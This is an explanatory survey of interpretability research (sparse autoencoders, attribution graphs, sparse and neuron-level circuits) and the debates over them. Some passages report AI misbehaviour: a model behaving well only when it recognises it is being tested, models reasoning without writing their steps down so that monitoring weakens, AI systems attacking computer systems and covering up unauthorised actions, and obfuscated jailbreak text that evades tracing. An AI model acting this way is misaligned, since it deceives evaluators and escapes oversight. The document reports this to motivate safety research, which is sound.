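If dictionary features are the units a model uses, they should help people with practical tasks. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this on the detection of harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. Classifiers based on sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, and the team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

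*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, tested probes on many data sets. Probes that used dictionary features sometimes outperformed ordinary linear probes on individual data sets but did worse on average. Adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results.

Supporters can fairly reply that a dictionary, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples, so its real use is to reveal what nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers could find a single feature for errors in code in Claude 3 Sonnet without needing to suspect that it existed. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also examined tasks of this kind, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods gave similar results.

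*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, says that it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions of sparse autoencoders, but that this is different from believing that the current ones are great. A feature's label can also be correct even if the feature performs worse than a probe. For example, an Arabic feature that missed some Arabic words could do worse than a probe trained specifically to find them. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature often fails to respond to the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different feature is active there instead.

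### Readable features in random networks

Another objection is to the ratings themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so it should contain no interesting features.

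Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model explain them. The language model then used each explanation to judge whether marked words in new examples would activate the feature. The explanations scored about as well for many of the random models as for the trained ones. The scores were little better than chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector at each occurrence. The difference between trained and random models was clearer in small models, which fits an earlier test in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. They found features for single words such as "file", along with others that made little sense.

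A random network can produce readable features because it can preserve structure already in its input. In most of the random models, each word still has a fixed vector, so "file" always enters the network the same way. More generally, suppose the input is Dz, where z is a list with only a few active features and D contains their directions. If a layer multiplies this by a random matrix R, the result is (RD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder may be able to find them. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random layers can also strengthen such patterns, but they left open which effect matters more in full models.

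They do not claim that trained models have no meaningful features. To find a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not capture, they measured how many different words activate each feature. In random models, features in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few words, while in trained models they became less tied to single words in later layers. A feature for errors in many kinds of code is therefore much better evidence of learning than a feature for the word "file", although both could get a high score. A good score shows that someone can predict when a feature is active, but it is little evidence of whether the model learned the feature or uses it.

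This objection applies less to the interventions. The autoencoder was not trained on the features' effects on the output, and patterns in the text alone can hardly explain why those effects match the labels. But researchers have closely checked these effects for only a small number of features, many of them chosen because they were easy to describe, whereas the automatic scores cover random samples of features.

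### How good are the names in 2026?

Researchers in 2026 have tried to make the tests stricter. In February, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues wrote in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that a growing number of negative results cast doubt on whether autoencoders recover meaningful features at all. Their checks include tests on artificial data whose true features are known and comparisons with random baselines. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies image models, adds captioning to the automatic ratings and compares the resulting descriptions with ones people wrote. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and in November *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presented them as the modern way to learn a dictionary from a network's activations.

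Sparse autoencoders have let researchers name many parts of distributed representations, including some that no single neuron represents. But these names are less reliable than those of the tests in a decision tree. A reader can tell exactly which texts will pass a test for the word "not", whereas a feature's label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", only summarizes examples. Nearly all the text that strongly activates that feature is about the bridge, but other landmarks can activate it weakly. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure how often a feature fails to respond when its concept is present.

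A feature's label is most trustworthy when the feature is strongly active and ablating it changes the output as the label predicts. A feature's inactivity is much less informative. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception, but warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them, so these features could be active simply because a text mentions a lie. And since the dictionary is incomplete, the absence of activity in these features would not show that the model was being honest.

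## Tracing how a language model reaches one output, from 2022

Naming a feature does not explain how a language model arrived at a particular word, whereas the path through a decision tree explains the tree's output for every input. Since 2022, researchers have looked for a comparable explanation by tracing circuits of connected parts inside language models.

Most of this work concerns transformers, which alternate between attention layers and layers of neurons. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several heads, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens to copy from. A layer of neurons then processes the information at each token separately.

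### A circuit for one kind of sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object. By changing the model's activations and watching the output, the researchers found 26 attention heads that take part and sorted them into seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of these classes. Name-mover heads produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one, the subject "John".

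Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads could do the task without the rest of the model, whether the list left out any heads that mattered, and whether it included any that didn't. The results supported the explanation but showed gaps in it. The circuit covers a single sentence pattern, and GPT-2 small gets only about 80 per cent of such sentences right.

Attention heads are also large components. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out that a large component plays many unrelated roles in other text, so a label like "name mover" may not hold outside this task. They wanted circuits made of smaller components.

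### Building an attribution graph

Their method, developed at Anthropic, traces one output at a time. It starts by replacing the model's neurons with features that are easier to name. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites the activations of a layer, but the replacement has to imitate what the neurons do, by taking the activations that go into them and predicting what comes out. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, so the device is called a cross-layer transcoder. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the lists of feature activities at the first three layers, the predicted output of the neurons in layer 3 is

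ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where the matrix D₁₃ holds the contributions that features in layer 1 make to layer 3, and so on. Training reduces the error of these predictions while keeping few features active. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. On average, 88 and 235 features were active on a token.

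Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the substitute, running on its own, agreed with the 18-layer model. To exclude trivial cases, they used only tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The two models had the same most likely token half of the time. The trees that TREPAN copied from networks agreed with those networks on 86 to 96 per cent of examples, though they had only two answers to choose from, rather than thousands of tokens.

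Because of this gap, the method builds a version of the substitute for each prompt (the text given to the model). This version takes its attention patterns from the original model and adds an error term wherever the substitute's activations differ from the original's. The error terms guarantee that its output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

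Once the attention patterns are fixed, the features influence one another by addition. The edge from one feature to another equals the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a feature for capitals and −1 from an error term. These three edges add up to its total input of 4. The explanation stops at the error term, since nobody can label it or trace it further back.

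Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a pruning program keeps the parts that most influence the output, directly or through other features. The table shows how pruning changed the graph for one prompt that called for an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to the graph's important parts that comes from features still in the graph.

| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness score |
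|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person reading a decision tree doesn't face this trade-off. Izza and colleagues' method shortens a path by removing only tests that provably make no difference.

People then sort the remaining features into groups and label the groups. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym.

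The finished graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change the activity of a group of features in the original, often to the opposite of its normal value, and check whether later groups and the output change as expected from the graph. Over many pairs of features, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but became less similar over the layers after that.

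### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that make naming a capital more likely. The Texas and capital features together activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

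Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed groups of features in the original model, and the results matched what the two-step route predicts. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

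Lindsey and colleagues got stronger evidence by swapping features. They identified the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing features might change an answer by damaging the model, but random damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state that the researchers had put in. Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't an American state also worked, but sometimes required a larger change.

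The experiments do not show how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer. Two routes in the model lead to the same word at once, whereas an input follows only one path through a decision tree.

Arithmetic also runs along parallel routes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, some features work out the last digit and others estimate the rough size of the sum, and together they produce 95. One feature in the middle of the graph is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. A mathematical limit explains why the model needs such a step before it can represent the sum. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

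input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of sums. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. Like the single unit that can't handle "not good", it needs an earlier layer to combine the inputs.

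The interventions on this circuit mostly fitted the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers had also mislabelled features when they looked only at examples of ordinary text. For instance, they took the feature for "6 and 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could run every two-digit addition, a complete check that few topics allow.

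### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even the graphs for those cases capture only a small part of what the model does.

One reason the graphs can fail is that they treat attention patterns as fixed. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that this is because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show the interesting step, in which an attention head picks out "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model picked the option marked as correct but not how it recognised 1945. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs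 to explain attention patterns as well, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. A path through a decision tree includes absent words as well as present ones, for example "the review does not contain 'not'".

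Unusual text can also be hard to trace. Ameisen and colleagues wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's rules often write in unusual ways.

Making the graphs easier to read can make them less faithful. In a puzzle that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a substitute model with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged the chain into features at the first layer. But the graph with separate layers also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph leaves this out.

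Anthropic released the software for this method in May 2025, so other researchers can check it for themselves. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published with the release, describes the graphs as partially revealing a model's steps. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since built their own versions and that the released library works with smaller open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

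### Training a model to have short circuits

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits are more likely to be readable, instead of searching for readable circuits in an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

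Such a limit can rule out a less readable solution. The two small networks for "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" each have six nonzero weights, but the counting network also has one bias. A limit of six nonzero parameters would allow only the separating network.

To measure circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program looked for the smallest set of model parts that could still perform it with all other parts frozen at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

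The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the type of closing mark. The circuit does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model frozen. Across the tasks, removing only the circuits badly damaged performance.

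The circuit for closing lists is more revealing because it led to predictions. Python marks a list with square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. It treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one bracket gives 0.1. But two brackets in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also made the model treat a flat list as nested by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before it.

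These explanations cover few tasks so far. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and fully worked through their circuits, which took about a day per task. In the circuits for more complicated tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several neurons. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

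Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a given model size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Using a larger model improves both the circuits and the predictions, but keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult.

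One way to avoid this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between their activations. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

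### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs describe a model's activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead decompose the weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They worked mainly at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

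W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v and writes that amount in the direction u. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Many different sums give the same matrix, so training has to search for a useful one. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token, and training reduces how many it counts as needed. Removing all of the other pieces, some of them or only a fraction of each should not change the output. This test is stricter than only removing them all at once. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing just one changes the output, so the method has to count both as needed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and also searches for those that change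 the output most.

The method allowed up to 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, and the model needed 205 of them on average at each token. The table shows how well the pieces predict text without the remainder. The last column compares them with the original model at earlier points in training.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
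| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the needed pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training. The description also breaks down under a determined search for harmful combinations. After 20 steps of searching, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure that is zero when they are identical, and after 160 steps they differed by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that resisting every such search would not necessarily be desirable, but they acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust at that level.

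With each method's usual training, the pieces did better than transcoders, needing fewer active parts for the same accuracy. That clear lead disappeared when all the methods trained on the same objectives, although the pieces still coped better with objectives they had not trained on. The method also works on attention layers, where it found functions that several heads share. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and they edited the weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. Such edits help test an explanation, since a wrong account of the weights would probably lead to the wrong change.

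### A path and a circuit compared

The table sets these methods beside a path through a decision tree whose tests check for words.

| | Tree path | Attribution graph | Circuit in a sparse model | Pieces of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact? | Yes | No, error terms fill the gaps | Nearly, on its own task | No |
| Complete? | Every test that ran | The most influential features | Every part the task needs | The pieces the method counts as needed |
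| Source of the names | The tests themselves | People, afterwards | People, afterwards | People and language models, afterwards |
| Inputs covered | All | Useful for about a quarter of prompts tried | A few simple tasks | Any text, but few circuits traced |

The tree's clearest advantage is exactness. An attribution graph normally leaves out some features, and a reader can't tell from the graph whether they mattered, whereas a test missing from a tree's path would be a programming error. Having named tests is a smaller advantage than it seems, because readers of some of the more accurate language trees, such as those in Magerman's parser, would also have to work out the names afterwards.

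An attribution graph also explains the model's output on only one prompt, and its parts may not apply to other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A feature that looked in one graph like a general feature for saying "during" was active in only some of the contexts. In a decision tree, by contrast, a test has the same meaning for every input that reaches it.

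But a circuit can describe a general method better than a path can. The averaging circuit for brackets is a short rule that applies to every list, and it let people predict errors on lists they had never tried. That circuit came from a sparse model doing a simple task, however, and nobody has yet given such an account of a large commercial model's behaviour as a whole.

### Two laboratories change their aims

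Much of this work was meant to break a whole model into parts that people could understand. Two of the leading teams have since prioritized other work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had moved from complete reverse-engineering to problems that, if solved, would directly help make advanced AI safe.

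They were disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own. Dictionaries of features still had large errors, with no sign that these would go away. Interventions gave unclear results because other parts of a model can compensate for a part that researchers switch off. Models designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with the best ones. The behaviour that matters had also become more complicated, with long written reasoning, many turns of conversation and the use of outside tools. An attribution graph explains a single token, but a decision made in this way can depend on thousands of tokens.

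Nanda and colleagues also argued that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, the rate fell unexpectedly to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers didn't have to trace a circuit, but their result doesn't explain how the model recognised the tests.

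The team described reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and said researchers should judge it by whether it helps with real tasks. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that this standard would steer people away from basic science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The two sides disagreed about where to put effort, but neither claimed that anyone could already understand a large model completely.

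Anthropic's interpretability team had made full decomposition its main long-term goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of detail.

Written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring language models. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or programs can check these steps for signs of trouble. The check fails if the important steps happen only in the activations. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Anthropic models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes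 that methods for inspecting activations directly are now more urgently needed.

The other pressing reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did, and Lindsey notes that the answer often depends on what the model was representing at that moment or which details of the situation influenced it. The team is still asking how a model came to do one particular thing, but it now tries to answer without first breaking the whole model down into parts.

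## The argument over single neurons, 2017 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs replace a model's neurons with other units because many researchers had concluded that neurons were mostly unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was a mistake. Other groups had begun to study neurons again. Their results matter for the old criticism of networks, which starts from the claim that a neuron has no name.

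### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In 2017 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable or unfavourable. A single threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent for a classifier that used all the units. The threshold amounts to a decision tree with one test, although computing the value it tests requires the whole network. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively.

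The best-known evidence against treating each neuron as representing one concept came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in it that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit, the original example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" among these neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

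Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a rater blindly score neurons from a one-layer model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, then tested each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activity. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in that activity.

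The second figure is low partly because a neuron with a clear function when strongly active can still fail the test if its weak activity fits no simple description. The explanations also covered what activates a neuron, but not how it affects the output. Later studies changed both the test and what the explanations covered.

### Circuits made of neurons

Even readable neurons would be of little use if each behaviour involved too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that neurons describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, so a circuit made of neurons need not be larger. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, first published the work in November 2025.

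Their method uses gradients to find the important neurons. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one activation changes. The simplest version multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient, so a neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 contributes about 2 to the output. This is an estimate, because the gradient may change as the activation falls towards zero.

A circuit made of neurons needs no substitute model, unlike Anthropic's attribution graphs, because neurons are parts of the model itself. But it still leaves out whatever the method classifies as unimportant.

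### The old examples reconsidered

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the question. Goodfire sells interpretability tools to businesses, according to the podcast Latent Space, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership.

Cammarata starts with the car circuit. A network that stores a feature in superposition also has to recover it, so if InceptionV1 had stored "car" among its dog neurons, some later neuron should have combined their activations. Cammarata says that no neuron does this, and that the spread from cars to dogs was ordinary generalisation. He also knows of no other published circuit with the structure the theory requires.

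Another possible explanation for the cat-and-car neuron is that it responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata believes this, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). People can find something in common between almost any two things, so this explanation needs a test. If it is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes on other objects, and respond less strongly to cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V.

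Much of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had a clear meaning, and Cammarata still gets messy late layers when he retrains the original design. But when he adds design changes that engineers have since developed to help deep layers learn, and keeps the size and training data the same, he judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable.

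He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars. The theory of superposition suggests a different result, in which a smaller network packs more unrelated features together.

If other researchers confirm these results, tangled neurons will look more like a fault of certain designs than a general property of distributed representations. The early critics could still be right about the networks they examined. Thrun and Craven said only that neurons "typically" or "often" lack a clear meaning, which was true of InceptionV1's last layer.

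### Counting jobs in a language model

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It counts poles instead of neurons. A neuron that computes max(0, z) never has a negative activation, but many recent language models use neurons that multiply two sums:

a = s(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the list of incoming activations, g and u are two lists of weights, and s(z) is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z. This function is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large, so the first factor, s(g · x), works like a gate. If g · x is 3, the first factor is 2.86. The neuron's activation is then 5.7 if u · x is 2, and −5.7 if u · x is −2.

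The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. A positive activation therefore adds a multiple of w, and a negative activation subtracts one. Each sign is called a pole, and the two poles can have different functions.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The share of whole neurons with one main job would be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 81 per cent of neurons, and those jobs could still differ. Some neurons, however, make little use of one pole.

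The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who includes the weak activity could call this three jobs or one broad one. Cammarata found that in some of its apparently unrelated jobs, the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool he was using had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

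He thinks that most of the remaining mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which the set of inputs a neuron detects grows by small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic, even though anyone who watched it develop could follow each step.

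Such a neuron is a little like a test in Aug-Tree, the program by Singh and colleagues that checks a text for any of several related phrases. Aug-Tree gives the full list of phrases, which a person can edit, but a researcher has to find a neuron's phrases by trying texts and can miss some.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and asks readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper.

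### Removing, grouping and describing neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, appeared in November 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that they left the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token, unchanged.

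A 2.9 per cent rise in loss can mean more than a small drop in ability, because late in training even small reductions in loss can take a great deal of computation. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, a 4.8 per cent rise was equivalent to going back to the point 27 per cent of the way through training. The equivalent will differ in a much larger model.

Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does. A neuron's connections can show this even when its activations do not, as in the counting network. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activation and how later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

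AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them in plain English, which Tigges and colleagues then tested. A language model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

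In the third test, a simulation, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a language model predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. When the neuron was strongly active, these predictions repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could repair.

Random passages make the first test easy, because a passage about Colorado usually stands out among them. A language model can also be highly accurate and still raise many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 100, and the model is right about 95 per cent of those passages and 95 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 passages, the model will correctly pick 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires strongly, but it will also pick 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16 per cent of its picks will be right.

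Heap and colleagues had already found that explanations of sparse autoencoder features could score about as well for networks with random weights as for trained ones. The simulation is stronger evidence than the detection test because it measures whether a description captures something the rest of the model uses. But the 73 per cent figure applies to one neuron at a time. Each token uses hundreds of neurons in every layer, so errors could accumulate if descriptions replaced them all.

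The descriptions are also most accurate where neurons are most active. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is among its highest or lowest 3 per cent. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* looks at a wider range of activity and finds that even neurons that stand out for one concept respond to others, but different concepts tend to produce different strengths of activation, with little overlap. A neuron's activation might be around 2 for one concept and around 5 for another.

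If so, a researcher could label ranges of activation instead of whole neurons, much as C4.5 splits numerical features at a threshold. The label would then depend on the neuron's exact activation, and the researcher would need several labels for a neuron that the Goodfire researchers might say has one main function.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier descriptions of neurons covered only what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also examined what neurons add to a model's output. They did part of this work through Anthropic's Fellows programme.

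One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic to anyone who reads only the prompts. But in both, it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

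Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The share of neurons that respond to more than one kind of text could be higher, because a neuron can respond to each kind on separate occasions. The John neuron responds to at least two kinds, and a reader would still have to look at the prompt to know why "John" was the right word.

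Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to see whether they kept their effect, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had suspected that a model might represent the same concept differently in each layer, in which case a label from one layer would be little help in the next.

The third question was how models store facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Llama's information is distributed, as it was in Hinton and colleagues' small 1986 network, but people can often name the parts of Llama that hold it, whereas the units in the 1986 network had no clear labels.

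In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether such neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found the same weakness in sparse autoencoders. Neurons have the advantage over sparse autoencoders of not requiring a trained dictionary.

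The neurons did better at changing what a model writes, where adding their outputs worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had been trained further. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. They could do this because further training starts with the original neurons, and their results suggest that it often reuses the functions those neurons already have.

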